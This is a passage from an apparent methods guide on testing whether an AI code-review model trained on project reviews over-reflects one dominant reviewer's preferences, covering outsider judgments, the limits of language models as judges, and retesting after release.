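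If the outsiders mostly choose the full model's answers about defects, the model learned something worth keeping from A's comments. An even split on style suggests that her style comments reflect personal taste. If the outsiders mostly prefer the answers of the model trained without her comments, those comments are making the full model worse for people outside the project. With one verdict on each of 100 cases, a split closer than about 60 to 40 could be chance. The team should also compare the full model with the randomly reduced one, since the outsiders may prefer the full model only because it learned from more data.

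How often the two models disagree also matters. If they disagree on 8% of changes and the outsiders prefer the model without A on two-thirds of those, dropping A improves the answer on 5.3% of all changes and worsens it on 2.7%. An overall score would rise by only 2.7 points, even though 8% of the answers were different.

The overall ranking can also stay the same when reviewers disagree on individual comparisons, as it did in *Whose Gold?*. Even when the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other, which happened in 2,885 comparisons, the experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. The team should therefore save each outsider's verdicts and read the individual cases.

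Using language models in place of the outsiders is risky. *Whose Gold?* tested three models as judges. They agreed with the crowd 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts, and they reversed their verdict on 24% to 45% of comparisons when the two answers swapped places. People don't fully agree with each other either, even about a single feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) rewrote chatbot answers to change one feature at a time, and agreement among its human judges ranged from 72% for length to 86% for vagueness, excluding ties and complete splits.

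Outsiders also don't know the project's conventions. They need its style guide and enough of the surrounding code to understand a claim about a bug. If the model will review only this project, its other maintainers should judge the style cases, because they will have to follow the advice.

### Failure after release and when to test again

A tool can pass all of these tests and still repeat one reviewer's requests too often, because it reviews far more changes than any person. Suppose Ines reviews half of the pull requests and asks for an early return in 30% of them, while her colleagues review the other half and ask for one in 2%. Overall, 16% of pull requests get this comment. If a tool learns Ines's rate and reviews every pull request, 30% get it, almost twice as many.

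The clearest sign that Ines dominates the model is that developers who work with Ines accept the tool's style comments, while those in other modules or projects dismiss them as unwanted rather than wrong. An average acceptance rate can hide this difference, so the team should calculate the rate per module and per developer. Another possible sign is that early returns spread through code Ines has never reviewed.

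A dominant reviewer's blind spots are harder to notice, because people rarely complain about comments the tool didn't make. If Ines rarely comments on error messages, the tool may rarely mention them too. The team can sort the bugs that reached users by type and compare those types with the subjects Ines seldom raises.

The paired tests need few resources, so the team can run them on every new version of the model. The team should add new pairs each time and hide some from the people who train the model, who might otherwise tune it to pass. Retraining without the top reviewer is worth repeating when the reviewer weights change, when the largest influence share rises noticeably, or when one person takes over a module. If the top reviewer leaves, the team should test again even if the model hasn't changed, because the tool may be enforcing preferences that no current maintainer holds.

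Yu and colleagues found that reviewers who stay on a project also change, even over only seven months. A project that retrains on recent reviews could therefore repeat all the checks about once a year, using test cases from the latest months.
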